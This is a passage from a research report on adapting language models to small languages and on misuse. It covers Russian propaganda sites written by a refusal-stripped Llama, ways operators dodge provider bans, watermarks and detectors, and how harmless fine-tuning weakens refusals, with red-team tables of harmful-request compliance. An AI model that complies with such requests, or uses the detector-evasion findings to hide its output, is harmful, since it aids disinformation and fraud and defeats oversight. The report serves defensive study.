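Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles published on 84 of the network's sites between December 2024 and December 2025. They used a language model to search the articles for leftover instructions, and it flagged 238 of them (9%), on 50 of the sites. Of these, 115 included comments by the model that wrote them about its task, 81 included an identity it had claimed, such as an expert with 30 years' experience, and 42 included stray English. These counts are approximate because the search made mistakes and nobody checked it against human labels.

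One article, however, leaves little doubt. It included a model-generated checklist stating that the text followed ten editorial instructions, among them to condemn Zelensky and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and to write favourably about Vladimir Putin. Anyone who had read the article before publication would surely have deleted the list. The operators seem to have cared more about filling the sites than about how well the articles read.

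### Which models wrote the French articles

To find out which models had written the articles, Icard and colleagues relied on the idea that a language model changes less when it rewrites machine-written text than when it rewrites human text. They had seven models rewrite the CopyCop articles and 2,385 articles from real French newspapers, then measured how much of each text survived:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text),

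where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If it takes 600 such changes to turn a 2,000-character article into a rewrite of the same length, the similarity is 0.7.

All three Llama models on Insikt Group's list of suspected models changed the CopyCop articles less than the newspaper articles. Mistral and a model based on it did too, though neither was on the list, and the difference was largest for Mistral. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more.

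This is weak evidence for any particular model. The type of article accounted for only about 2% of the variation in similarity. The CopyCop articles also differed from the newspapers in ways other than authorship, such as having about a third as many quotations, which might affect how much a model changes. The test supports the Llama attribution and makes Mistral a possibility, but it could not have identified a model outside the seven.

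### What the case shows about fine-tuning

"Fine-tuning" can refer to three things in this case. The first is changing the Llama models so that they would not refuse requests, which someone outside the network had done. The second is training models on Russian state media. Dougan asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to train models "from the Russian perspective", but there is no public evidence that this training took place. The third is adaptation to another language, for which there is no evidence.

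| Claim | Main evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| A language model wrote many of the articles | Leftover instructions on 50 of 84 French sites | Shown |
| The operators ran the model themselves | Login page, script in a television interview, Dougan's statements | Very likely |
| It was a version of Llama 3 without refusals | Stated knowledge date, Dougan's remarks, rewriting test | Likely |
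| They also used a Mistral model | Rewriting test | Possible |
| They trained a model on Russian state news | Dougan's request to TASS | A stated aim only |
| They adapted a model to a new language | None | Not shown |

An English-centred model with little extra training in French might produce this stray English, but so might a model with more French training. Some of the English was only website boilerplate, such as an invitation to subscribe. It appeared in 1.6% of articles, much less often than in the Italian passages from the original Llama models. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but newer models clearly require less adaptation for a large European language.

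Armenian would be a better test of whether the operation needs adapted models. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined sites that the operation probably used before Armenia's parliamentary election that year. The sites' Armenian was fluent, but Russian words appeared mid-sentence, and some words had a Russian stem with a correct Armenian ending. DFRLab suspects automatic translation from Russian but could not confirm it. Even a small Gemma 4 model could reliably distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical Armenian before any adaptation, so the operators could plausibly have produced this text with an unadapted model.

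CopyCop is therefore good evidence that a state-backed operation values having a model it controls, but it provides almost no evidence about how useful language adaptation is.

### Reach and the problem of distribution

NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* reports 55 million views for Storm-1516's stories about France. DFRLab counted 149.5 million views for 15 campaigns about Armenia, from 475 posts on X. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 190 invented stories since August 2023, with those in the first quarter of 2026 appearing at twice the previous year's rate. JD Vance, then a US senator, publicly repeated the yacht story when explaining his opposition to further support for Ukraine.

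Recorded Future rates this reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and measures how far a story spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. CopyCop's stories routinely reach the third and fourth categories, spreading across several platforms and sometimes into mainstream media. At least one story has reached the fifth, in which prominent people repeat it.

None of these figures measures how many people believed a story. One person can view a post several times, and the Armenian posts got only about one like, reply or other interaction for every 850 views. The view counts also cover only social media posts and videos, not the articles on the websites.

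This supports the objection that distribution limits influence operations more than writing does. According to Meduza, the X account that spread the most Storm-1516 stories had over 630,000 followers. DFRLab has moderate confidence that some accounts were paid to promote the Armenian stories, and one X user has claimed to receive $100 a post. If every post in the Armenian sample had cost that much, an average campaign of 32 posts would have cost $3,200. Paying a person $100 to translate the story would add about 3%, so free translation would barely change what the operators could afford. Not every post was paid for, but producing the videos also costs money.

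Publishing more text doesn't guarantee readers either. Recorded Future believes the Pravda network probably publishes more than CopyCop, but singles out CopyCop for how consistently its stories reach a wide audience. In August 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation that had built a fake think tank, with copied academic work and its own index of national sovereignty, but seemed to have reached only a small audience.

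But easily produced text can help with distribution. A site full of ordinary news looks more credible when someone clicks through from a social media post, and fake accounts need ordinary material to publish between the posts that matter. The objection is also much weaker for someone who already has an audience. A local politician with 20,000 followers can reach them without building a network of accounts and needs only a steady supply of posts.

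The Armenian campaigns give another reason to doubt the threat to small languages, at least from foreign states, because a campaign about a small country doesn't have to use its language. English accounted for 91% of the posts in the sample, and Armenian appeared in only two of the 15 campaigns. DFRLab concludes that the aim was to influence how outsiders saw Armenia more than to persuade Armenians. Similarly, DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes four false stories from July and August 2026 as an attempt to undermine international trust in the Baltic states.

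### Fraud in languages that scammers once wrote badly

Better text should matter more in fraud. A fluent message costs a scammer the same to send as a clumsy one, so if it raises the share of recipients who pay from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the takings double. Romance and investment scams also need weeks of conversation, and without an adapted model, a group that wants victims in a new country would have to recruit people who speak the language.

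Scammers have already used AI to produce text in languages that few outsiders learn. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Operation Wrong Number, in which a group probably based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to produce fake job offers in languages including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The offers promised high pay for trivial tasks, such as liking posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes other scams, including romance scams.

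These cases show that scammers find it worthwhile to write in such languages, but not how much more money they made by doing so. The scammers used a hosted chatbot, not a model they had adapted. This is evidence against a large marginal risk from adaptation, because an ordinary account was enough to write in Kinyarwanda.

An adapted model would help a scammer mainly where chatbots write the language badly or the provider keeps closing the scammer's accounts. To answer a suspicious victim, it would also have to do more than the Italian model did. That requires instruction tuning, and few small languages have natural conversations to train on. A scammer who needs only a convincing first message has a much easier task.

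### Why small communities may be more exposed

In a small community, the language is a reason to trust someone. Hardly any outsider can imitate written Walliserdeutsch, so readers treat a message in the dialect as proof that the sender belongs. An Italian who receives a message in good Italian learns almost nothing about the sender, since tens of millions of people could have written it. Speakers therefore stand to lose more when a model learns to write a language that outsiders have rarely written.

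There are also fewer people to catch false stories. A platform with a few thousand users in a language is unlikely to employ many moderators who read it, and a community with two newspapers can't support many fact-checkers. Recorded Future warns that Russian networks could still do significant damage in countries that researchers watch less closely than the United States, France or Germany.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, about topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 answers. The researchers deliberately chose such topics, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. But many local subjects in a small language have hardly any coverage, and a few dozen planted articles could be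 most of what a chatbot finds about them.

Small communities have defences too. Their members know which newspapers exist, so a new one with no known journalists would attract attention. Native speakers often notice wrong words, although the Walliserdeutsch test showed that some can still be deceived. Many speakers also read a more widely used language and can check a story in it.

The net effect is unknown. The argument from belonging is plausible, but the survey that tested persuasion used only English articles and American readers. Researchers could test the argument directly by showing bilingual people the same false message in either their local language or the national one, and comparing how many believe it.

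### Hosted models and models nobody can switch off

Most bad actors don't need to adapt a model, because hosted models already write many languages well. The operations OpenAI exposed in October 2026 are recent examples. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators set up a false research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But much of the centre's published research was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know who they were working for.

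The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and one outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes or replies. The articles spread further because real publications distributed them. OpenAI judged that both operations closely resembled those of the pre-AI age, with AI making "some of the workflows easier".

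For operations like these, the marginal risk of an adapted model is close to zero as long as the hosted model remains available, but the provider can withdraw access. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the chatbot refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person's requests to edit status reports revealed to OpenAI a much larger effort to suppress dissent. A provider can therefore refuse requests, close accounts and publish what it has learned, but it can do none of this when the model runs on the operator's own machine.

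Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, argues that this makes small open models well suited to covert work. Olejnik used four models that can run on ordinary hardware to write political replies in the voices of eight invented people, then used one of the models to judge how well all the replies stayed in character. The experiment shows that such a system can run without a provider. It doesn't show that the replies would persuade anyone, because no person rated them. All the replies were also in English.

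Olejnik also wrote that no state had been confirmed to run a significant operation with hosted models, since relying on an outside company risks discovery. DC Weekly had already run one in 2023, and the Russian and Iranian operators later did the same despite the risk. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't offer its service in Russia. Providers can stop misuse, but they are slow to do it. The Iranian articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the operation had been placing articles for over a year when OpenAI exposed it.

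Running one's own model also has drawbacks. Recorded Future thinks CopyCop's choice to do so makes it harder for the network to produce text without telltale mistakes, because removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. The operators apparently accepted this in return for independence and fewer Western views in the output. Open weights provide these benefits even without teaching the model a new language. Adaptation adds to them only if existing open models write the target language badly.

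### Where the marginal risk is largest

Adaptation therefore makes misuse easier mainly in languages that have enough text to train on but that existing models still write awkwardly. There can't be many of these, because few of the languages in FineWeb2 have 10,000 documents, and the ones existing models handle best need no adaptation. The table gives a judgement based on the evidence so far, not a measured ranking.

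| Language | Best alternative | What adaptation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Large languages such as Italian, French and Turkish | Hosted chatbots and open models as downloaded | Little beyond a more convincing news style |
| Languages with tens of thousands of documents that general models write awkwardly | Hosted chatbots with visible faults, or hired writers | The most: fluent text in bulk, from a model that nobody can switch off |
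| Languages with very little text, such as Walliserdeutsch | People who speak the language | A few short passages that may deceive some readers |

Pashto and Somali may belong in the middle row, since web collections hold hundreds of thousands of documents in each. That depends on how well the newest hosted and open models already write them, which only a test with native readers can measure. The row will also shrink as general models improve. Italian, for example, would have been in it when the first Llama came out but no longer is.

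The bottom row is less reassuring than it looks, because some harms don't need much text. A single message that seems to come from a neighbour could be enough to defraud someone. But a criminal who wants only a few messages can instead pay or pressure a native speaker to write them.

A foreign state probably gains less than its resources suggest. It can hire translators and, judging by the Armenian campaigns, often prefers to write in English anyway. It mainly gains independence from providers. A scam group has more to gain, since it needs long conversations in a language its staff don't speak, but it also needs a model that converses well, and it has nobody to check the output.

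The largest marginal risk may come from people inside the community, such as a local political group with a few technically skilled members and little money. They can collect the articles, correct the model's mistakes and post through accounts that their neighbours already follow. They lack only the time to write, and the model can do the writing for them. None of the documented cases is of this kind. Such a case would be harder to recognise, because a native speaker would delete the kind of stray Russian and English text that helped investigators understand how CopyCop worked.

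## Detecting text written by adapted models

Once an operator deletes giveaways such as the leftover instructions on CopyCop's sites, detection has to rely on less visible patterns in the text, which software can detect better than people. In the Italian experiment, one program distinguished passages written by the fine-tuned 65-billion-parameter Llama from real ones with about 80% accuracy, compared with 64% for the panels of readers. But the program relied on the same fine-tuned Llama, which someone investigating a suspicious website would not have.

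### How the methods work

The simplest method runs a text through a language model and averages the log-probability of its tokens, which is the training loss with the sign reversed. A model's own text usually scores high because the model drew each token from its own probabilities, while human writers more often choose words the model gave low probability. The detector flags any text that scores above a threshold, which has to be set using known examples of human and model text. It can wrongly flag human writing that is also very predictable, such as a weather report.

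Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, reduced this problem by comparing each text with altered versions of itself:

d(x) = log p(x) − E[log p(x̃)].

Here x is the text, x̃ is an altered version, and E is the average over many altered versions. A second model produces these versions by hiding random two-word stretches, 15% of the words in all, and filling the gaps. If the first model generated the text, most changes replace its wording with wording to which it assigns a lower probability, so d is large. If a person wrote the text, the changes raise the probability about as often as they lower it, and d is near zero. The program then divides d by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities. A passage with a log-probability of −300, whose altered versions average −318 with a standard deviation of 6, scores 3. A passage at −330 whose altered versions average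 −333, with the same standard deviation, scores 0.5.

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random synthetic text as more likely to be synthetic than a random human one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. DetectGPT reached 0.95 on English news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, while the best earlier zero-shot method reached 0.81.

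DetectGPT needs the generator's probabilities and a gap-filling model that works in the language. Puccetti and colleagues could use one made for Italian, but many smaller languages have none. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids gap-filling by comparing each token with others the model could have produced at the same point, but it still works best with the generator's own probabilities.

A trained classifier learns to tell human from model-written text using labelled examples, without needing these probabilities. It is usually made by fine-tuning a small model for analysing text in many languages, such as XLM-RoBERTa. The examples have to resemble the texts it will check. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues, classifiers trained mostly on English failed completely on German news, while DetectGPT did about as well as in English.

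The fourth method, watermarking, marks the text as the model writes it. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, describe two families. In the first, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and the rest, often differently at each position, and the program makes green tokens slightly more probable. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens g in a text of T tokens and compute

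z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the green share of the vocabulary. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of human text should contain about 100 green ones. A count of 130 gives z = 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts. The second family, which includes Google's SynthID-Text, leaves the probabilities unchanged on average and uses the key to steer the random draw.

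Both families of watermarking methods work inside the software that generates the text. The operator of an open-weight model runs that software and can choose not to add a watermark, so a missing watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Classifiers on the Italian articles

To test likelihood-based detection, Puccetti and colleagues had each Llama model continue the openings of 100 real passages, then cut all the texts to 150 tokens. DetectGPT's AUROC was five or six points higher for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, although readers had found the fine-tuned models' text harder to identify. The plain likelihood score performed about equally well on both. Neither method detected the switches into English that readers had noticed in the original models' output.

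The 80% accuracy also depended on setting the threshold at the median score, which works only when half the texts are synthetic. On a real news feed, that threshold would flag half of all articles, however few were synthetic.

To test classifiers, the team fine-tuned three newer models (two sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B) on a full collection of about 130,000 Italian articles. They then trained XLM-RoBERTa to distinguish the models' articles from real ones.

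| Labelled training texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | below 56% in most set-ups |
| 4,000 | 81% to 86% |
| 8,000 | 84% to 92% |

Half the training texts were synthetic, so useful accuracy required about 2,000 articles known to come from the model being detected. A content farm could be well established before anyone had collected that many, and investigators would need some other proof that a machine had written them. Choosing the human-written half is also difficult, because investigators may not know what the content farm trained on. When the team simulated this by drawing some of the human texts from a second collection, of crime news, accuracy with 8,000 texts was consistently lower.

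### Why the base model matters

An investigator without the content farm's model could try to build a substitute by fine-tuning a public base model on similar news, then use its probabilities in DetectGPT. Puccetti and colleagues tested substitutes fine-tuned on 3,981 articles, 3% of the number used for the generators. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Stand-in | Text by Llama 2 13B | Text by Llama 2 7B | Text by Mistral 7B |
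|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

When the stand-in and the generator shared a base model, the stand-in did nearly as well as the generator itself, which scored 0.87, 0.88 and 0.94. When their base models differed, the stand-in scored between 0.48 and 0.63. Even the two sizes of Llama 2, which share a tokenizer and a developer, were poor substitutes for each other.

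More fine-tuning didn't help a stand-in built on the wrong base model. A Mistral model tuned on the whole collection scored 0.35 on text from Llama 2 7B, meaning it rated real articles as more likely to be synthetic than the synthetic ones about two times out of three. Puccetti and colleagues suspect that tokenizer differences are responsible. Another likely reason is that a model trained on Italian news assigns high probability to real Italian news and lower probability to another model's imitation of it. The plain likelihood score fell to 0.20 for the same pair, which fits this explanation. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.20 into 0.80, but an investigator would first have to know that the base models differed.

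So the main obstacle is identifying the base model. A text's probability depends on the model used to calculate it, and the text doesn't show which model to use. Averaging the scores of the three lightly tuned stand-ins gave an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.73, even though one of the three always had the right base model. A real investigator would have dozens of candidates, and the generator might be a hosted model whose probabilities nobody outside the company can see.

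### What private fine-tuning does to detectors

A larger experiment in English separates the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of language. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated about 505,000 Twitter-style posts on 11 controversial topics. They used four models from OpenAI and Meta, both as released and after fine-tuning on 800 or 2,000 real tweets. The fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model.

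GPT-4o as released was easy to recognise, partly because it wrote long posts full of emojis. After it was fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets, its posts were close to human ones on most of the measured features, and every kind of detection got worse.

| Accuracy on GPT-4o's posts | As released | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
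| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The first row shows the best case for defenders, who would rarely have thousands of labelled posts from the model they are trying to detect. News articles should be easier to classify than tweets because they are longer. But English already has more detection tools than any other language, so better tools for small languages can't be expected to solve this problem.

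Stand-ins were also less useful than in the Italian study. For the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of about 0.80 when it used the generator's own probabilities. When it used those of a model tuned from the same base on a different number of tweets, the AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.74, about the same as with the untuned base. The results may differ from the Italian study's because tweets are short, but the studies also used different versions of DetectGPT.

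Classifiers transferred somewhat better. One trained on posts from the Llama 3 8B model tuned on 2,000 tweets identified that model's posts with 80% accuracy. Classifiers trained on posts from other fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's, reached 68% to 73% on the same task, while those trained on posts from untuned models reached only 50% to 54%, close to chance. This suggests a newsroom would get a better classifier by fine-tuning a few open models on local news and training it on their output than by collecting text from ordinary chatbots. The advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because the fine-tuned models in this experiment all learned from the same pool of tweets and received the same prompts.

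### Does training in the target language help?

Three benchmarks have tested detectors in languages other than English. *CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025) covers Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian, using news and social media posts. *IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers eight widely used languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

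The table compares classifiers trained on these languages with the best method that needs no such training. The F1 score combines the share of texts of each kind that a detector finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and 100 is perfect. Scores should not be compared across rows, because the Indian scores are averages over deliberately difficult conditions.

| Benchmark | Measure | Trained classifier | Best untrained method |
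|---|---|---|---|
| Macko and Kopal, seven languages | AUROC | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Devalla and colleagues, Telugu | F1 | 96 | 76 |
| Devalla and colleagues, Hindi | F1 | 85 | 78 |
| Devalla and colleagues, Tamil | F1 | 95 | 77 |
| Wu and colleagues, eight languages | F1 | 99.96 | 83 |

Ready-made classifiers, trained by their developers on other data, did worst in the Central European test, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.67. Training on suitable languages therefore makes a big difference, but the training data doesn't always need to include the target language. Macko and Kopal had too few social media posts to train on Slovak or Slovenian, but their best detectors still scored at least 0.94 in both. Training on two or more languages worked better than training on one. Detectors trained only on Croatian averaged 0.86 on Slovenian, even though the two languages are neighbouring and closely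 related.

Earlier studies reviewed by Macko and Kopal found that translating a text into English before checking it made errors more likely. A newsroom with no detector for the local language may be tempted to do this.

The untrained methods are hard to rely on because their results vary widely across languages and generating models. LRR, which combines two measures of how predictable each token is, scored 78 in Hindi, the best of these methods, but 49 in Telugu. In the Central European test, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.97 on text from one Llama 2 model and 0.63 on text from a Mistral model. A defender who doesn't know which model generated a text can't tell which of these results to expect.

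Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2026), in *TRIDENT AND SHAKTI*, propose a detection method that doesn't require access to the generating model or its probabilities. A language model translates a text into English and back, and the method measures how much the text has changed. Synthetic text tends to change less. The method outperformed the alternatives on the paper's Hindi data, which includes output from Sarvam-1, a model made for Indian languages. But its results depend on the choice of translation model, and low-resource languages often have no good one.

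Training detectors on the target language therefore closes most of the gap for text from well-known models. This has not been shown for privately adapted models, because all three benchmarks used text from public models. Devalla and colleagues needed only 500 training texts per test to get high scores, while 2,000 were too few for most of the Italian classifiers. Devalla and colleagues' texts were at least 400 tokens long, which makes detection easier, but the fine-tuned Italian models were probably also harder to recognise than ordinary chatbots.

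None of these languages is as short of text as Somali, let alone Walliserdeutsch. A classifier also has to start from a model that has learned the language, so the languages that most need adaptation will often have the weakest detectors.

### Watermarks outside English

Nemecek and colleagues tested six watermarks on three open models in 11 languages, allowing one false alarm per hundred unmarked texts. On base models, the average detection rate was at least 93% for four of the six watermarks. On the instruction-tuned versions, it was below 70% in 16 of 18 combinations of watermark and model. SynthID-Text did best, with rates of 91% and 94% on two of the models but 60% on the third.

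Averages also hide differences between languages. With a Qwen base model, one watermark was detected in 82% of the Hindi texts and 17% of the English ones. With a Gemma base model, another was detected in none of the texts when all languages shared a detection threshold, but in 80% when each language had its own. Some of the unmarked text used to set the shared threshold was in the wrong language, which pushed the threshold too high. A watermark can therefore appear to fail because the model sometimes slips into English.

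Other studies have found similar differences between languages. *TextSeal* (2026) reports its lowest detection rate, 51%, in Japanese and attributes it to the model having less choice at each token. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes watermarking existing text by having Llama 3.1 rephrase it. At the same watermark strength, Spanish, French and Russian texts lost more of their meaning than English ones, although the tool that measured meaning may work better in English.

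*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reached an average AUROC of 0.996 in six languages by adjusting the watermark to each language's grammar. Its detector needs a program that labels parts of speech, which many small languages lack. All these watermarks help detect text only from operators who leave them switched on, such as companies that host their own models.

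### Why most alarms can be false

Test sets usually contain equal numbers of human and synthetic texts, but real news feeds don't. If a share π of articles is synthetic, and a detector flags a share s of the synthetic articles and a share f of the human ones, the share of its alarms that are correct is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

If a detector correctly classifies 80% of both human and synthetic articles, and 50 of 1,000 articles are synthetic, it would flag 40 of the 50 synthetic articles and 190 of the 950 human ones. Only 40 of the 230 flagged articles, or about 17%, would be synthetic.

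A stricter threshold makes a detector's alarms more reliable. If the detector flagged 1% of human articles and still caught 60% of the synthetic ones, about 76% of its alarms would be correct, though it would miss 20 synthetic articles. Many detectors can't catch that many with so few false alarms. When Wu and colleagues limited false alarms to 1%, the F1 score of Binoculars, a widely used untrained method, fell from 76 to 60. XLM-RoBERTa's F1 score on languages missing from its training data fell from 97 to 88.

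A threshold can also stop working when the texts change. In Hindi, Devalla and colleagues made small alterations to the synthetic texts, and XLM-RoBERTa still ranked them above the human ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But its F1 score, which depends on the threshold, was only 61. In the Central European test, simple alterations reduced XLM-RoBERTa's ranking almost to chance, cutting its AUROC from 0.95 to 0.52, while a detector built on a larger Llama model fell only from 0.97 to 0.94.

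False alarms can do harm, for example if a platform removes a small newspaper's articles. Some texts are also part human and part synthetic, such as an article that a reporter writes and then asks a chatbot to polish. The best classifier tested by Wu and colleagues scored 97 when it had to recognise such texts as a third category, but 76 in languages it hadn't trained on. Dawkins and colleagues point out that AI can help people write in a language they don't know well, and that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others.

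### Judging sites and accounts

Newsrooms and platforms usually need to know whether a site or account is deceptive, which they can judge by combining results from many texts. If the same 80% detector checks 100 articles from one site, it should flag about 20, and rarely more than 28, when people wrote them all, but about 80 when a model did. The detector can therefore easily tell these two sites apart, even though it is nearly useless for judging a single article.

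The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they won't be. A genuine newspaper that prints mostly formulaic police reports may set off far more false alarms than average. It therefore makes sense to compare a site with established newspapers that cover the same subjects in the same language. A site that mixes synthetic articles with copied ones would fall between the two extremes and need closer reading.

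Investigators can use evidence from outside the text without knowing the base model. They can check whether a site's named journalists exist, who registered the site, whether it publishes more each day than its staff could write, and whether its articles copy other outlets. The best-known count of AI content farms also comes from human investigation. According to Puccetti and colleagues, the monitoring company NewsGuard had identified 49 in May 2023 and 840 by June 2024. Nemecek and colleagues put its more recent count at over 3,000.

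For social media, Dawkins and colleagues recommend looking at profiles, posting frequency, groups of accounts that act together, and any images and links. This matters especially when a campaign fakes public support by posting as many invented people. Each post may express an opinion that real people hold, so checking its facts would not reveal the deception.

In a small language, even a few journalists can keep a public list of real news outlets whose editors are accountable for what they publish. Puccetti and colleagues propose something similar for society at large. A detector can help the journalists decide which unfamiliar sites to examine first, as long as nobody treats its score as proof.

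## Checking safeguards and deciding how to release an adapted model

Text from an adapted model is hard to detect once it is online, so before release the model's builder needs to test how the model now responds to harmful requests and contested questions, then decide who may use it.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

In the last stages of training, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. Further training can weaken these refusals, as it can other abilities, because nothing in the loss rewards the model for continuing to refuse. Instruction data may even work against refusals, since ordinary requests with helpful answers contain no examples of refusing. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the weakening as a structural property of fine-tuning, because it occurs even with harmless data.

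Learning a new language seems to carry the same risk. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies. In one of them, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that training models on harmless data in new or invented languages weakened their safeguards. Safeguards are often already weaker outside English. Another study in the review, by Shen and colleagues (2024), found that safety training helped mainly in languages well represented in pretraining.

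A base model such as the first Llama has no trained refusals to lose, so a builder who starts from one has to add safety training. A builder who starts from an instruction-tuned model has to check that its safeguards still work.

### Refusals before and after training in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, measured how fine-tuning on harmless data affects safety in English, Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They used instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They had a model generate 1,000 ordinary English requests with answers, checked that none involved anything harmful, and machine-translated them into the other languages. They then trained each model on the set with LoRA, one language at a time,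 and repeated every run with three random seeds.

The team tested refusals with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. They ran it in English and in the training language, using translated requests that native speakers had corrected. A program translated the answers into English, and a judge model decided whether each one complied with the request.

After training on Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In tests of the same model in English, training on English hardly changed its compliance, and training on other languages generally reduced it. A builder who tested only in English could have concluded that the training had done no harm.

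The table shows the share of harmful requests with which the smallest model in each family complied, before and after training.

| Model | Trained on | Tested in English | Tested in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
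| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Training on Hindi made the Llama model comply with harmful requests more often in English and less often in Hindi, so a test in one language can't replace a test in the other. The Qwen model complied less often throughout, but it also became worse at answering harmless requests. The team suspects that its general abilities had deteriorated.

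The training settings explain part of the effect. When the team scaled LoRA's correction by 2 instead of 8, the Gemma model trained on Portuguese complied with 36.8% of requests in English, only slightly more than before training. Its compliance rate in Portuguese still rose from 17.7% to 42.5%.

A builder can't rely on tests of general ability to reveal such changes. The small Gemma model's exam scores tended to rise along with its compliance, while the small Llama model's exam scores fell as its compliance rose. Measuring the change inside the model doesn't work either. Hawkins and colleagues compared the model's internal state h after 44 harmful prompts with its state after 44 harmless ones:

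v = mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts.

They then measured how far v moved during training. English training moved v furthest in five of the six models, but often left compliance in English closest to its original level. In the Llama models, compliance rose most when v moved least. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models, refusals were more frequent when v moved only a little.

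A model can comply with more harmful requests after training without having lost its refusals. Before training, the models usually complied less often in other languages than in English, perhaps because they wrote those languages too badly to give a usable answer. If so, a model whose Portuguese improved would give harmful answers more often even if its habit of refusing stayed the same. The harm to users is similar whether the model lost its refusals or improved its Portuguese, but the remedy may differ, because the model may never have learned to refuse properly in Portuguese.

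The results are least certain for languages with little text. Reviewers found that 17% of the sampled Irish training examples were inaccurate translations, compared with at most 2% in any other language. Only 74% of the sampled Irish and Tagalog answers kept their meaning when translated back into English. The study also used translated requests and answers, so it doesn't show the effect of training on 40,000 native articles. A few runs with larger models gave similarly mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B complied more often in English after training, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters complied less often.

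### Models tuned for Southeast Asia

Tuning a model for a region doesn't guarantee that it behaves well in the region's languages. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) tested six models in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, Singapore's creole-like variety of English. Two of the models, SEA-LION and SeaLLM, had been tuned for Southeast Asian languages. In one task, the team asked each model to turn hateful statements into engaging social media posts. The table shows how often each model produced a hateful post.

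| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 10% | 18% | 23% | 28% | 34% |
| SeaLLM | 9% | 60% | 43% | 39% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 54% | 75% | 70% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 57% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
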